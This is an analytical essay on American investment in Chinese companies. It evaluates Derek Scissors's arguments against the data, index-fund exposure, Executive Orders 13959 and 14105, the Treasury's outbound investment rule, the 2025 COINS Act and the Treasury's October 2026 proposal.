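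For the rest, the MSCI China index is a better comparison because it includes Alibaba and Tencent. By MSCI's published returns, which count dividends, the index roughly doubled in dollar terms over the same four years and then lost almost 40 percent in the next two. If American holdings had simply followed the index, they would have grown from $516 billion to about $1 trillion by the end of 2020. On this rough calculation, prices explain about half of the rise or somewhat more, and new purchases could still account for several hundred billion dollars. A 40 percent loss would then have reduced American holdings from $1.4 trillion to about $850 billion, which is less than the actual total at the end of 2022, so there is little sign here that Americans withdrew money overall.

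Scissors was more careful elsewhere in the same testimony, writing that in 2020 American investors had made huge paper profits, invested hundreds of billions of new dollars, or both. The best reading of the evidence is that they did both.

### What a company gains when Americans buy its shares

Much of the new money would not have reached Chinese companies either, since a company receives cash only when it issues new shares. According to Lysenko and colleagues, Chinese companies raised $19 billion by selling shares on American exchanges in 2020, more than in any year except 2014, when Alibaba went public. American holdings of Chinese securities grew by an average of about $221 billion a year in that period. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since Americans also buy new shares in Hong Kong and foreigners buy them in New York, but they show that treating the whole increase as funding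 for Chinese companies would be misleading.

The usual reply is that demand for existing shares makes it cheaper for a company to raise money later. Suppose a chip designer needs $1 billion for a new laboratory. At $100 a share it must sell 10 million new shares, but at $80 it must sell 12.5 million, and its existing owners give up more of the company. A higher share price also makes it easier to pay engineers in stock or buy a competitor. And venture capitalists are more willing to fund a start-up if they expect to sell their stake to the public at a good price.

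The reply is sound, but the effect could be small. It depends on how far the share price would fall if Americans stopped buying, which depends in turn on whether Chinese or other foreign investors would replace them. A lower share price might have little effect on research at a company as large and profitable as Tencent, but it would matter more to a loss-making chip company that must keep issuing shares. Scissors did not estimate the effect for either kind of company.

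### How index funds put savings into Chinese companies

Many Americans own Chinese shares through index funds without having chosen them. The index provider MSCI decides whether a market is open enough to foreign investors and which of its shares are suitable, then generally weights each company by its market value. Index funds copy those weights, so if Chinese companies make up a quarter of an emerging-markets index, about $250 of every $1,000 a saver invests in a fund that tracks it goes into their shares. When MSCI adds a Chinese company to an index, every fund that follows the index closely has to buy its shares.

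Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In August 2023, they wrote to MSCI and to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about these investments. National Review's *House Committee* (2023) quoted their complaint that Americans were "unwittingly funding" companies that build weapons for the Chinese military.

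Staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP checked American funds against eleven government lists of companies with suspected links to the military, forced labour or other abuses, and published the results in April 2024 in *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies*. In 2023, 526 funds from 152 asset managers had about $6.5 billion in 63 companies that were on the lists or affiliated with companies that were. MSCI's indexes accounted for $3.7 billion of this, and BlackRock had invested at least $1.9 billion. Some of the holdings were clearly military, including $178 million in the group that builds China's J-20 stealth fighter.

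The sum is well under 1 percent of the $910 billion that Americans had in Chinese and Hong Kong securities at the end of 2022. The largest holding was $1.1 billion in China Overseas Land & Investment, a property developer. The telecommunications company ZTE accounted for $403 million and iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software, for $134 million. The committee described the holdings as money "provided" to the companies, although funds had presumably bought many of the shares from other investors. But it did not count companies that work on sensitive technology if neither they nor their affiliates were on any list.

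MSCI and BlackRock each told the committee that they had little freedom to drop particular companies. Index providers said that asset managers could pay for custom indexes that excluded those companies, and asset managers said that their funds followed the indexes. BlackRock offered an emerging-markets fund with no Chinese shares. But the committee found no fund or index designed to exclude only the companies on the lists, so an investor who wanted to avoid them had to avoid Chinese shares entirely or choose shares individually.

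Scissors writes about portfolio investment in general and does not mention index funds in his 2024 testimony or his 2023 post, but his proposed ban on "all American investment" in critical sectors would cover them. Such a ban would be easier to enforce on a few large index companies and fund managers than on millions of savers. But MSCI or the fund managers would have to judge which of hundreds of Chinese companies work on a banned technology, and index funds are cheap largely because nobody has to study the companies in them.

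### The earlier ban on military-linked companies

The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, one of the exceptions to Scissors's claim of "no restrictions at all", began with Executive Order 13959, which President Trump signed in November 2020. The order barred Americans from buying securities of Chinese companies that the US government had linked to the military. Lysenko and colleagues note that it covered China's three big state telephone companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, all of which then traded in New York. President Biden amended the order in June 2021, extending it to surveillance technology and putting the Treasury in charge of the list. The ban also applies to funds that hold the companies' shares.

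So the claim is wrong for portfolio investment, the category Scissors thinks others neglect. His statement that the Biden administration had taken no action by May 2024 also overlooks the 2021 amendment. His claim is stronger for technology, because the order applies to companies by name.

Evidence from the House Select Committee on the CCP suggests that the ban works for the companies it names. MSCI treated them as ineligible for its indexes while they were on the list. When the government removed some of them, MSCI added those companies within one to three months of their becoming eligible again. But the ban does not automatically extend to affiliates. In 2023 American funds had $609 million in China Tower, which owns mobile phone masts and whose main shareholders are the three telephone companies under the ban. This supports Scissors's objection that Beijing can move work from a company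 on the list to one that is not. The objection matters more because the Treasury's 2025 technology rules exempt publicly traded securities.

### The data Scissors wants

Neither Scissors nor his opponents can say how much of the $910 billion supports advanced technology. In his 2023 post he asked whether the money was going into "shoes or surveillance". He had already proposed collecting accurate data as the first step in *What to Do About American Investment in China*, his AEI report of May 2023. He was still calling for more transparency after the Treasury's rules took effect, in the National Review article *Investing in an Enemy* (Scissors 2025).

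In 2024, the first of Scissors's seven recommendations was that Congress require the Treasury to publish American holdings of Chinese securities each year, broken down by sector and counted by nationality. He recommended that the sectors be narrower than those the Commerce Department uses for direct investment, and that the Treasury update the overall total every quarter.

Second, he recommended that Commerce publish more detail on direct investment and study whether it could trace that money through offshore centres too. At the end of 2022, the largest categories of direct investment on the mainland were wholesale trade, at almost $19 billion, and computers and electronic products, at just over $17 billion. In Hong Kong, more than half was in holding companies, a category that doesn't show what the money eventually paid for.

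The first recommendation looks feasible. The U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Securities as of December 31, 2024* (2025) already sorts America's foreign holdings as a whole by industry, and the Federal Reserve economists have a method for assigning securities to China. Combining them would produce much of what Scissors wants, though the Treasury's category "computer and electronic product manufacturing" is far too broad for his purpose. Even with narrower categories, large companies would be a problem, because a table that puts each company in one sector cannot separate, for example, Alibaba's online shops from its AI development.

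Scissors did not ask how much of the change in American holdings of Chinese companies, including those with offshore listings, came from net purchases and how much from price changes. That split would settle his argument about new money by showing how much Americans had sent or withdrawn. In the same report, the Treasury provides a similar split for holdings of all foreign shares, which grew by about $600 billion in 2024. Higher prices added roughly $490 billion and net purchases added $150 billion, before a small downward adjustment.

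### What restrictions would cost investors

Scissors argued that restrictions would cost investors little. The Shanghai index was lower in April 2024 than in January 2010, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen from 1,100 to 5,000. He thought a loss was unlikely, but estimated that it would have been not much more than $3 billion a year if the government had barred half of the increase in holdings between 2017 and 2020 and investors had earned three percentage points less on that money elsewhere.

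His figure is correct only for a single year's increase in holdings. Holdings rose by $884 billion over the four years, or about $221 billion a year. Half of that, the amount barred, is $110 billion, and a 3 percent loss on it is $3.3 billion. But the money barred in the first year would still be earning less in the second, when another $110 billion would be barred. By the end of the fourth year the total barred would be $442 billion, and investors would be losing about $13 billion a year.

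The mistake does not weaken his conclusion much. Thirteen billion dollars is less than 0.1 percent of the $15.8 trillion in foreign securities that Americans held at the end of 2024, and a ban on a few technologies would affect far less than half of Chinese investment. The estimate also treats the whole increase as new money, although a good part of it probably came from higher prices.

However, it leaves out any loss from forced sales. If the law made every American fund sell the same Chinese shares by the same date, prices would probably fall before the funds finished selling, and buyers elsewhere would get the shares cheaply. A ban on new purchases alone would avoid most of that loss but leave existing holdings in place. Scissors did expect a strict law to lower the share prices of exposed American technology and financial companies, but for no more than a year.

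## Executive Order 14105, the Treasury rules and the 2025 law judged by his tests

Ordinary shareholders have not had to bear such costs, because the restrictions the government adopted exempt publicly traded securities. On 9 August 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, directing the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and to require reports of others. The Treasury issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule is still in force, but the COINS Act of December 2025 requires a new version, which the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

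### How the rule in force works

The rule applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also keep the foreign companies it controls from making banned investments.

The other party must be a "covered foreign person". Usually this is a company that works on a covered technology and has its legal home, headquarters or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company elsewhere also counts if Chinese owners hold at least half of it.

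The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists the kinds of deal the rule covers, including buying shares, setting up a joint venture, building a factory, and investing in a foreign fund likely to invest in companies the rule covers. Americans also may not direct a foreign fund to make an investment that the rule would forbid them to make themselves.

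Prohibited transactions are banned. Notifiable transactions are legal, but the investor must report them to the Treasury within 30 days of completion. The main categories are:

| Technology | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Chip-design software, advanced chipmaking machines, the most powerful AI chips, logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging, supercomputers | Designing, making or packaging any other chip |
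| Quantum technology | Quantum computers and their critical parts, some quantum sensors and networks | None |
| AI, by purpose | Systems intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
| AI, by computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |

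A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the Chinese company is on certain government lists, such as the Entity List. The Treasury does not review deals one by one, so investors must find out for themselves what a company does. They can break the rule if they had reason to know the facts but failed to ask.

Suppose a California venture fund wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private company in Shanghai that is training a language model. The fund is a US person and the company is Chinese, so how the rules treat the investment depends on the model. If the company intends the model for the Chinese military, the investment is illegal whatever the model's size. If the model is a general chatbot, the fund has to ask how much computing power was used to train it.

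The number of operations used to train a model is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training text). DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the Shanghai company's model were the same size, the fund could invest and report the deal to the Treasury. The rule's main computing threshold was therefore too high to cover one of China's best models when the rule took effect.

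Suppose a saver in Ohio puts $1,000 into an emerging-markets index fund, which uses some of it to buy Alibaba shares in Hong Kong. Alibaba develops large AI models and has its headquarters in Hangzhou, although it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. If its shares did not trade publicly, the fund would at least have to report the purchase.

But the rule exempts shares in funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so it does not affect the saver. It also exempts exchange-traded securities, so it does not affect the fund's purchase of Alibaba shares, and the result would be the same for $1 billion. The fund would lose the exemption only if its shares came with more than a small shareholder's usual rights, such as a board seat.

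### His criticisms and the case for a narrow rule

Scissors criticized the order soon after Biden signed it, telling The Wire China in autumn 2023 that the Treasury had never wanted to restrict outbound investment and that "unless Congress forces it, it won't do anything in the future". An early Treasury notice had left basic questions open, such as whether to cover AI used "primarily" for military purposes or only AI used "exclusively" for them. Scissors thought this vagueness would create loopholes and took it as a sign that the Treasury did not intend to follow through.

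In his May 2024 testimony, Scissors predicted that the order would "likely accomplish almost nothing, assuming it is ever implemented". The Treasury wanted to leave out stocks and bonds, the largest flow, and had not estimated how much investment the order would affect. It had asked the public for data on investment in the covered industries, which he thought the government should have started collecting in 2017 or 2018. He also warned that later administrations could void an executive order or decline to enforce it.

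The Treasury, then under Janet Yellen, defended a narrow rule, arguing that it should cover investments likely to bring "both capital and intangible benefits", such as management help and business contacts. This resembles Kilcrease's argument about "smart money" and explains the exemption for index funds, which supply only money. The Treasury also wanted to avoid unintended damage to other parts of the economy.

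Giovanna Cinelli, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, disliked the vague drafting as Scissors did, but for the opposite reason. She told The Wire China that AI is in everything from weapons to robot vacuum cleaners, so without a proper definition the restrictions could keep spreading. Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suggested that the vagueness might be deliberate, because one of the rule's main functions, in her view, was to produce data that would help the government decide what to restrict. That partly answers Scissors's complaint about missing information, but reports from private investors cannot show what happens to the much larger sums in listed securities.

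The argument that broad restrictions would badly hurt American business is weaker. Stewart Paterson of the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research group, calculated that American multinationals make only 2.6 percent of their sales in China. He called the possible loss a "rounding error" for the whole economy, though a few companies, such as Qualcomm, depend heavily on Chinese customers.

Business had also objected to the mandatory limits on investment abroad that President Johnson imposed at the start of 1968 to reduce the balance-of-payments deficit. A Commerce Department official later said that the limits had not greatly disturbed American investment overseas, because companies borrowed abroad instead. The present rule covers an American company's investment wherever the money comes from, so borrowing abroad does not avoid it.

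### What happened to his predictions

Scissors expected the rule to take effect in 2025, after the election, and it did. But he was wrong that the Treasury would do nothing unless Congress forced it, because the department finished the rule more than a year before Congress passed the COINS Act.

The order also survived the change of president, though Scissors had said that a new president could drop it. In February 2025 the Trump administration told the Treasury to consider extending the restrictions to biotechnology, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

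It is harder to say whether the rule has accomplished "almost nothing". The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or about 57 a year, from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. CSET counted the same yearly average of Chinese AI deals with American investors for 2015 to 2021, but the two figures are not really comparable because the notifications also cover semiconductors and several investors in one deal may each have to file.

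The number of notifications shows that some Americans still invest in these industries, but it cannot show how many investors gave up a banned deal, which is the effect that matters most. Even a count of abandoned deals would be hard to interpret, because American investment in Chinese companies had already fallen sharply before 2025. The available evidence fits a modest effect better than a large one.

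### What the COINS Act changed

President Trump signed the COINS Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It gave Scissors the statute he had wanted since 2018. The Act covers semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. It also extends the restrictions beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

Most of the 2025 law's definitions follow the existing Treasury rule, as Covington (2025) noted, and the law did not immediately change that rule. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicted no major effect on American investment abroad, but it appeared months before the Treasury published its proposal.

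The Act is less durable than it appears. Its provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments*, the Treasury secretary "may" ban investments in the listed technologies but does not have to. Another section of the Code requires the secretary to make investors report any covered deal that is not banned. A future secretary could therefore lift the ban on quantum investments, for example, and Americans could make them again as long as they reported them.

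#### Stocks and index funds remain exempt

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act exclude any investment in a security that trades on an exchange or over the counter, in any country. They also exclude securities issued by SEC-registered investment companies, including ordinary American index funds, and derivatives based on either kind of security.

The Act was therefore a setback on the point that mattered most to Scissors. Before December 2025, the exemption for listed securities was in a Treasury rule that a new secretary could have changed, but it is now in the statute. The Treasury may add other kinds of transactions, but Congress would probably have to amend the law before the Treasury could cover ordinary purchases of listed shares.

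Congress also added an exemption for banks that underwrite initial public offerings, according to O’Melveny. American banks may therefore help a Chinese AI company go public, which is when the stock market finances it most directly.

The Act offers one possible way around the exemption. It lets the president sanction companies in China's defence and surveillance industries, as Latham & Watkins explain, and those sanctions could cover listed shares. But the president does not have to use this power, and it applies company by company, an approach Scissors thinks Beijing can easily evade.

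### The proposal of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury, now under Scott Bessent, proposed a rule to implement the Act. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the existing rule applies, and the new one would not be retroactive.

The largest change is a flat ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence" system. The computing thresholds would be removed. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that AI is advancing too fast for a single measure of computing power to identify the advanced models. The new definition would also cover software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The California fund could no longer invest in the Shanghai company, even if the company's model were small.

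Under the proposed Treasury rule, the saver in Ohio could keep investing as before. The rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases, according to the Associated Press report *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

The Treasury also used its power under the Act to add biotechnology, which Congress had not listed. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make dangerous toxins or explosives, and those that make medicines or biofuels this way, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin by asking for notifications, to learn where the risks were.

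The Council for Innovation Promotion, an advocacy group for patent rights, supported the national security aim but warned of unintended consequences for American biotechnology (C4IP (2026)). One likely consequence is that European drug companies could still buy into promising Chinese research while American ones could not. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury is concerned about this. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners for similar rules, as Scissors urged in 2020.

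#### The Manus case

The proposal also widens the definition of a covered foreign person. Rhodium Group thinks this is probably a response to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. The American venture firm Benchmark Capital invested in Manus, and by May 2025 the Treasury was examining the deal. Manus moved its legal home to Singapore, and the Treasury struggled to justify its review.

Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen, company or government body could direct its management, even without owning half of it. It would also count if its main business activities were in China, wherever it said it was headquartered. A start-up could still avoid being counted by moving its staff and work abroad along with its registration, as long as nobody in China kept control. The definition is close to what Scissors wanted, a ban that applied regardless of where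 the companies were located.

### Too broad on technology, too narrow on money

His criticisms from 2023 and 2024 concern the order and its early drafts. He may judge the Act and the proposal differently, but his recommendations give a fair idea of where they meet his standards.

Both restrict technologies first and use lists of companies as a supplement. Scissors wanted three to six critical sectors. The Act has five, and biotechnology would make six. He also wanted Congress to choose the sectors because he distrusted the Treasury, but the Treasury added the sixth.

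However, the proposal covers AI as a whole, not the particular capabilities he had wanted the government to name. It may well cover a start-up that makes robot vacuum cleaners, Cinelli's example from 2023, although Scissors did not want to restrict investment in consumer goods. If so, a venture fund could not put $100,000 into that start-up, but an index fund could buy $1 billion of shares in a listed company with far more advanced AI, unless a separate sanction applied. This difference is hard to defend by Scissors's reasoning, which treats the money itself as the danger, but it makes more sense if the danger is the expertise that comes with the money.

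### Data, penalties and the agency in charge

Scissors's first request, for published figures on American holdings of Chinese securities by sector, remains unmet. The Act requires a report to Congress on enforcement and related matters by June 2027 and every year after that. Under the U.S. Code's *Public database of covered foreign persons*, the Treasury may, but does not have to, publish a list of covered companies. Neither the report nor the list would show how much of the money in Chinese stocks supports sensitive technology.

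The existing rule's penalties were already stricter than Scissors recognized. The rule rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which makes a wilful violation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, double what Scissors had proposed, though his fine would have been automatic for repeat offenders and the existing figure is only a maximum. The COINS Act places the new restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which has its own penalties, so the existing ones do not automatically carry over.

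The Treasury remains in charge. Strictly speaking, Scissors insisted on Defense Department control only if the government chose licensing over bans, and neither the Act nor the proposal sets up a licensing system. The proposal would still give the Pentagon some influence, because it would prohibit an otherwise notifiable deal if the Chinese company were on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

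The Treasury's recent conduct is the best evidence against Scissors's view of it. The department proposed a flat ban on AI investment and a restriction on biotechnology, neither of which Congress required. The Act did set the deadline, and Rhodium Group credits it with forcing the administration to review the programme. The Treasury could also still weaken both proposals in the final rule.

It should also have more money to enforce whatever it adopts. Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025), more than three times the roughly $45 million CFIUS had in 2025. Congress must still vote to provide the funds, because an authorisation only sets a limit.
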